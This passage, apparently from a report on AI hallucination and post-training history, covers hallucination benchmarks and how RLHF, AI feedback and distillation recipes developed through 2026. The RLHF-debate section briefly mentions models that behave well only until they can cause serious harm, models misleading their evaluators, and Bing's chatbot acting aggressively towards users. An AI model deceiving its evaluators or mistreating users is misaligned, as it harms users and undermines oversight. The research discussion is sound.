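| Knows little, rarely guesses | 5 | 8 | 87 | 8% | −3 | −19 |

The last model has a very low hallucination rate, but most of its answers are wrong. The first model has the highest rate, but only 13% of its answers are wrong. Which of the first two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and their ranking reverses when the penalty for one rises from 1 to 3.

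The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If the first model learned the answers to five of the nine questions it had declined, it would still give the same 12 wrong answers, but out of 16 failures instead of 21, so its rate would rise from 57% to 75%.

Something milder happened between two releases from Anthropic. The percentages for accuracy and hallucination rate come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the other two columns follow from them:

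| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0 | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8 | 43.4 |

The hallucination rate rose by 9 points, but the newer model gave only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions. It also gave about two more right answers, so the net score didn't change.

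### Where released models stand

When AA-Omniscience was released in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

In the current version, v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different effort settings, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise since 2025 understates the improvement. Scores on the public and private questions differ by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so it is unlikely that developers raised their scores by training on the published questions.

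Anthropic's lead now comes more from answering questions correctly than from declining to guess. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 has the same figures as the first invented model in the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guess far less, with hallucination rates of 4%. No Gemini model is among the top three on net score, so these two can each have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 12 more right answers than either of them, and at least seven more wrong ones.

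AA-Omniscience covers short answers that a model gives from memory. *HalluHard*, by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), tests longer conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. It has 950 opening questions, and another model writes two follow-up questions for each. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then finds the source, reads the full text where necessary, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist.

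The strongest system in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of claims, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 with search did about as well as Opus with search. These models have since been replaced, so the figures are current only as of February 2026. Older tests had become too easy by then. GPT-5 with search answered 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and models in the GPT-5 family made errors in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics.

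HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, because it tests whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates checked by hand, its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the source was correct and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

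Search mostly fixes the less common of the two failures, wrong references. According to the *HalluHard* website, it reduces their number, but models still often attribute claims to real sources that don't contain them. For example, one model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

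Errors also lead to more errors later in a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of incorrect references reappear, as we would expect if a model treats its earlier guesses as evidence. More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. It helped the GPT models but not DeepSeek's reasoning model, and it sometimes produced longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

Models usually declined to answer questions about completely made-up things. They did worse on obscure real things, filling in missing details with plausible ones. This fits the mechanism Anthropic's researchers described. An invented name leaves the default refusal in place, but a name the model has seen a few times may be familiar enough to switch it off. A test that uses only invented names will therefore make a model look better at admitting ignorance than it is.

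## How post-training practice developed from 2017 to 2026

In 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to write the answers its models learned to copy. By 2026, models wrote nearly all the training answers in the recipes developers had documented in detail. Developers mostly made the changes along the way to save money or fix a fault in the previous method, and rarely to reduce hallucination. But each change also affected whose knowledge the model learned to imitate.

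### Learning from comparisons, 2017–2020

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which researchers used to write by hand as a formula. That is hard for a task such as a robot's backflip, which people can recognise but can't easily describe in code or demonstrate. In Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people instead watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. The agents learned new behaviours from about an hour of human time. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

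Applying RLHF to language models took longer. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that in mid-2017 a prototype with an older type of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue texts in a chosen style and to summarise articles. The summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, which was an easy way to avoid the false statements that raters disliked.

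In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) wanted a better training method than imitating human summaries, because the SFT loss penalises harmless rewordings as well as invented facts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and trained models with PPO. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size.

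### From written answers to rated samples, 2022–2023

InstructGPT extended this method from summaries to a wide range of requests, so users no longer needed the few-shot prompts that GPT-3 had required to give useful answers. Contractors wrote the demonstrations. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The trainers could consult suggestions written by a model, so the data was partly model-generated.

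Writing good answers is slow, and some annotators do it much better than others. Fine-tuning on the model's own best-rated answers, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, reduces how much annotators have to write and avoids the complications of PPO.

While developing Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta's researchers collected 27,540 demonstrations and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. They therefore moved the annotators to comparing answers and collected more than a million comparisons. They repeatedly fine-tuned the largest model on its own highest-scoring samples, adding PPO only in the final round. The smaller models were also trained on the largest model's samples, so they were imitating a model with more knowledge than their own.

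### The argument over early RLHF research

ChatGPT's success prompted a dispute about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF. In January 2023, Christiano defended the work, arguing that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to thought human evaluations were too expensive for this, so they took little interest in the harder problems, such as actions whose consequences people can't judge, or a model that behaves well only until it can cause serious harm.

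According to Christiano, building the basic method made it easier to study those problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human evaluations.

Critics object that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitation worked nearly as well commercially and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered. His "wild guess" was that this work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Critics also object that RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing its causes. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF gives them realistic examples of models misleading their evaluators. Wen and colleagues later did this kind of research in an experiment on false persuasion.

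One critic responded that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to its free chat interface and to progress in the underlying models that the public had not noticed. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. He accepted that ChatGPT might have raised annual AI investment by 2% to 5%. The two disagreed more about how much its release had brought advanced AI forward, which Christiano estimated at one to four weeks and the critic at 8 to 16 weeks.

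The participants mainly disagreed about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Christiano pointed to a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and its RLHF successor. The critic cared more about preventing very bad answers, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Outsiders believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another participant blamed its behaviour on poor training data. InstructGPT clearly outperformed its SFT version, which suggests that RLHF added something substantial, but this comparison doesn't show how the public would have received a ChatGPT trained only with SFT.

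Christiano conceded to the critics that researchers could have waited to develop RLHF, because the follow-up methods it was meant to enable needed models about a hundred times larger than expected.

### AI feedback and cheap copies, 2022–2023

Comparing answers takes people less work than writing them, but collecting tens of thousands of comparisons still takes time, and comparisons about safety require people to read harmful text. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the safety comparisons with AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle and revised it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the revisions. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

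Written principles also make the aim of training easier to inspect than thousands of separate votes do. But a model judging answers from memory can't reliably correct errors about facts it doesn't know, so this method works better for teaching rules about behaviour than for improving accuracy about obscure people.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford built Alpaca using SFT with almost no human annotation. They started with 175 human-written tasks, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on that output, all for less than $600. Other groups trained models on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Gudibande and colleagues showed that such models picked up ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge.

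DPO next removed the need for PPO, another resource-intensive part of post-training, and put preference training within reach of small groups. In October 2023, Hugging Face combined DPO with AI feedback to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT generated the conversations for SFT, several models generated the answers for the preference pairs, and GPT-4 rated those answers, with no human ratings at any stage.

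### Checkable answers and long reasoning, 2024–2025

In 2024, most open recipes stopped after SFT and DPO, and companies published little about what they did beyond that. The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 that November, with its data and code, to close the gap between open and proprietary recipes. Training began with SFT on about 940,000 prompts, continued with DPO on pairs that included the model's own answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems whose answers a program could check with very little compute. The institute named this last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It post-trained its next base models in the same three stages, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.

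DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training rather than the final step. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO). It had the resulting model generate reasoning answers and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then fine-tuned the original base model on those answers and about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, and ran reinforcement learning again.

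DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. This was a return to training models to copy a stronger one, but the examples now contained worked reasoning as well as answers.

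The trend extended beyond these models. In the application studies from 2023 to 2025 that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, researchers increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning, and increasingly generated their data with open-weight models instead of paying for a company's API.

### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one of these newer recipes in full, including the data. Their Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the stages were:

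| Stage | Data | Who wrote the answers | How they were judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 examples | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Code tests, instruction checks and filters |
| DPO | 200,000 prompts | Qwen3 32B (preferred) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | By assuming that the larger model's answer is better |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | The model in training | Answer keys, code tests, instruction checks and an AI judge |

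Maths and science make up 42% of the SFT examples and code another 30%. Many prompts appear up to 16 times with different answers. Some of the prompts came from real users, but models wrote the reasoning. The researchers removed incomplete reasoning, programs that failed their tests and answers that mentioned other AI developers. They trained the model for two epochs and averaged the weights of two versions trained at different learning rates.

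After SFT, training the model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning unexpectedly made it worse. The same answers became useful in the DPO stage, when the researchers paired each with a much worse answer from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, so the preferred one doesn't have to be better than what the model could already write.

The last stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The training data included 30,186 prompts each for maths and precise instructions, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for general chat. For the 7B model, the researchers first sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. Qwen3 32B scored the chat answers from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. Some reference answers came from exam questions written by experts, so the researchers used human answers to grade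 the model's, as Goldberg had suggested in 2023.

Scores for the 32-billion-parameter version show what each stage contributed:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Maths and instruction following improved greatly during reinforcement learning, but factual recall, measured by PopQA, fell by 6 points from its peak. This drop is far larger than the usual variation between PopQA runs, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about 0.16 points. The score counts only correct answers, so we can't tell from it whether the model began to guess wrongly or to abstain. In the 7B version, recall fell by only 1 point during reinforcement learning.

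The whole 32B project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and nine of those days were for post-training. During reinforcement learning, generating the answers took about five times as much computation as learning from them. Using ready-made answers from another model avoids the computation needed to generate them, which helps explain why developers still begin with SFT.

The stages have no standard order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 was trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, while one version of Olmo 3 had no SFT stage.

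### Merging specialists, 2026

Training one model on many tasks at once can improve some skills while weakening others. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. They fine-tuned their model on the Olmo 3 reasoning data and more than 650,000 further examples, then applied DPO. Reinforcement learning on precise instructions produced an expert model that was good at following them but worse than before at maths and reasoning.

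One remedy is to train the general model to copy each expert's answers, but *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that this brings back behaviour cloning's problem of compounding errors.

On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the answers while a teacher scores every token. In Instella's version, the score of a token is

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

Suppose the student gives "Lyon" a probability of 60% and "Lille" 40%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 5%. The student scores ln(0.9/0.6), or +0.41, for writing "Lyon" and ln(0.05/0.4), or −2.08, for writing "Lille". The average score over the student's own output is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Unlike RLVR's single reward, these scores show where an answer went wrong.

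Liu and colleagues used the instruction expert as the teacher for half the prompts and a frozen copy of the initial student for the rest. The trained student kept most of the expert's gains without losing its earlier skill at maths.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a larger version of this method. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with SFT and GRPO, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe. The distillation step compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, because scores based only on the token the student wrote were noisy and often made training unstable. For tasks without an answer key, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the model itself, which scores answers against a written rubric and needs only a small number of human annotations.

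Other developers have adopted the approach. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialists, and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) has seven. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has two, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness and safety. But the approach may not always be worth the effort. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on teacher-written answers did just as well, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains.

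The main recipes compare as follows:

| Year | Recipe | Source of the training answers | Algorithm | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Reddit users, then the model | SFT, PPO | Summaries that people prefer |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Contractors, then the model | SFT, PPO | Following instructions |
| 2022 | Constitutional AI | The model, revising its own answers | SFT, reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Less harm with fewer human labels |
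| 2023 | Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | SFT | A cheap assistant |
| 2023 | Zephyr | ChatGPT and a pool of other models | SFT, DPO | Chat quality without human raters |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 | Mostly other models, then the model itself | SFT, DPO, RLVR | An open recipe to rival closed ones |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly its own earlier versions | SFT and GRPO, repeated | Long reasoning |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, then the model | SFT, DPO, GRPO variant | Fully open reasoning |
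| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | The student, scored by specialist teachers | On-policy distillation | Many skills in one model |

### What developers disclose

The table leaves out the strongest current models because their developers don't publish comparable recipes. Liu and colleagues describe the training data and methods of systems such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as opaque, and their weights and architecture as unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish test results for their finished models, but these don't show which stage or dataset produced an improvement.

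Developers of open-weight models release the parameters and often explain their algorithms, but usually disclose only part of the data and recipe. DeepSeek, for example, reports V4's distillation objective and the approximate number of teachers, but its description of that stage omits the number of prompts. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE also release their data and a checkpoint from each major stage. Much of the evidence about what post-training does therefore comes from these smaller models, and some of it may not apply to the largest systems.

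*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* calls on developers to disclose more about their RLHF training so outsiders can audit it and hold companies to account. For hallucination, the most useful disclosure would be who wrote the factual answers in the SFT data and whether anyone checked that the base model could already give those facts.

### Imitating a model instead of a person

When a model copies another model's answers, the knowledge gap in the imitation argument is between student and teacher, as Schulman predicted for Alpaca. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Developers often reuse data across models that know different things, so no single set of answers can match what each model knows. For example, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model trained partly on Olmo 3's examples, and Instella-MoE also used them.

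Some features of the newer data should reduce the problem. Most of Olmo 3's SFT examples concern maths, science and code, which depend less on obscure facts. Written reasoning also makes explicit some of the knowledge the teacher used. A student trained on each step of a calculation can learn to derive the result, whereas the answer alone might only teach it to guess. Written reasoning doesn't help with facts such as a birthplace, which the student has to recall rather than derive.

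Large-scale distillation may also pass on real knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues think this is the main reason the smaller Qwen 3 models, which learned from Qwen's largest model, beat Olmo 3 7B on knowledge tests, but they didn't test that explanation.

Training on the model's own samples narrows the gap further, but selecting only the correct ones doesn't close it. Suppose a model doesn't know the birthdays of 1,000 people and guesses at random, eight times for each person. About 22 of the 8,000 guesses will be right. A filter that keeps only correct answers will keep those 22 lucky guesses and discard any "I don't know". A teacher that knew all the birthdays would have supplied 1,000 answers that the model had no basis for, about 45 times as many.

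On-policy distillation can't make the student copy a fact that the student never produces, but it can still pass on the teacher's confidence. A teacher that knows the painter's birthplace will give "I don't know" a low probability, so training penalises the student for admitting that it doesn't know. The risk should be smaller when the teachers are specialists trained from the same base model as the student, as in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, because they start with the same factual knowledge.
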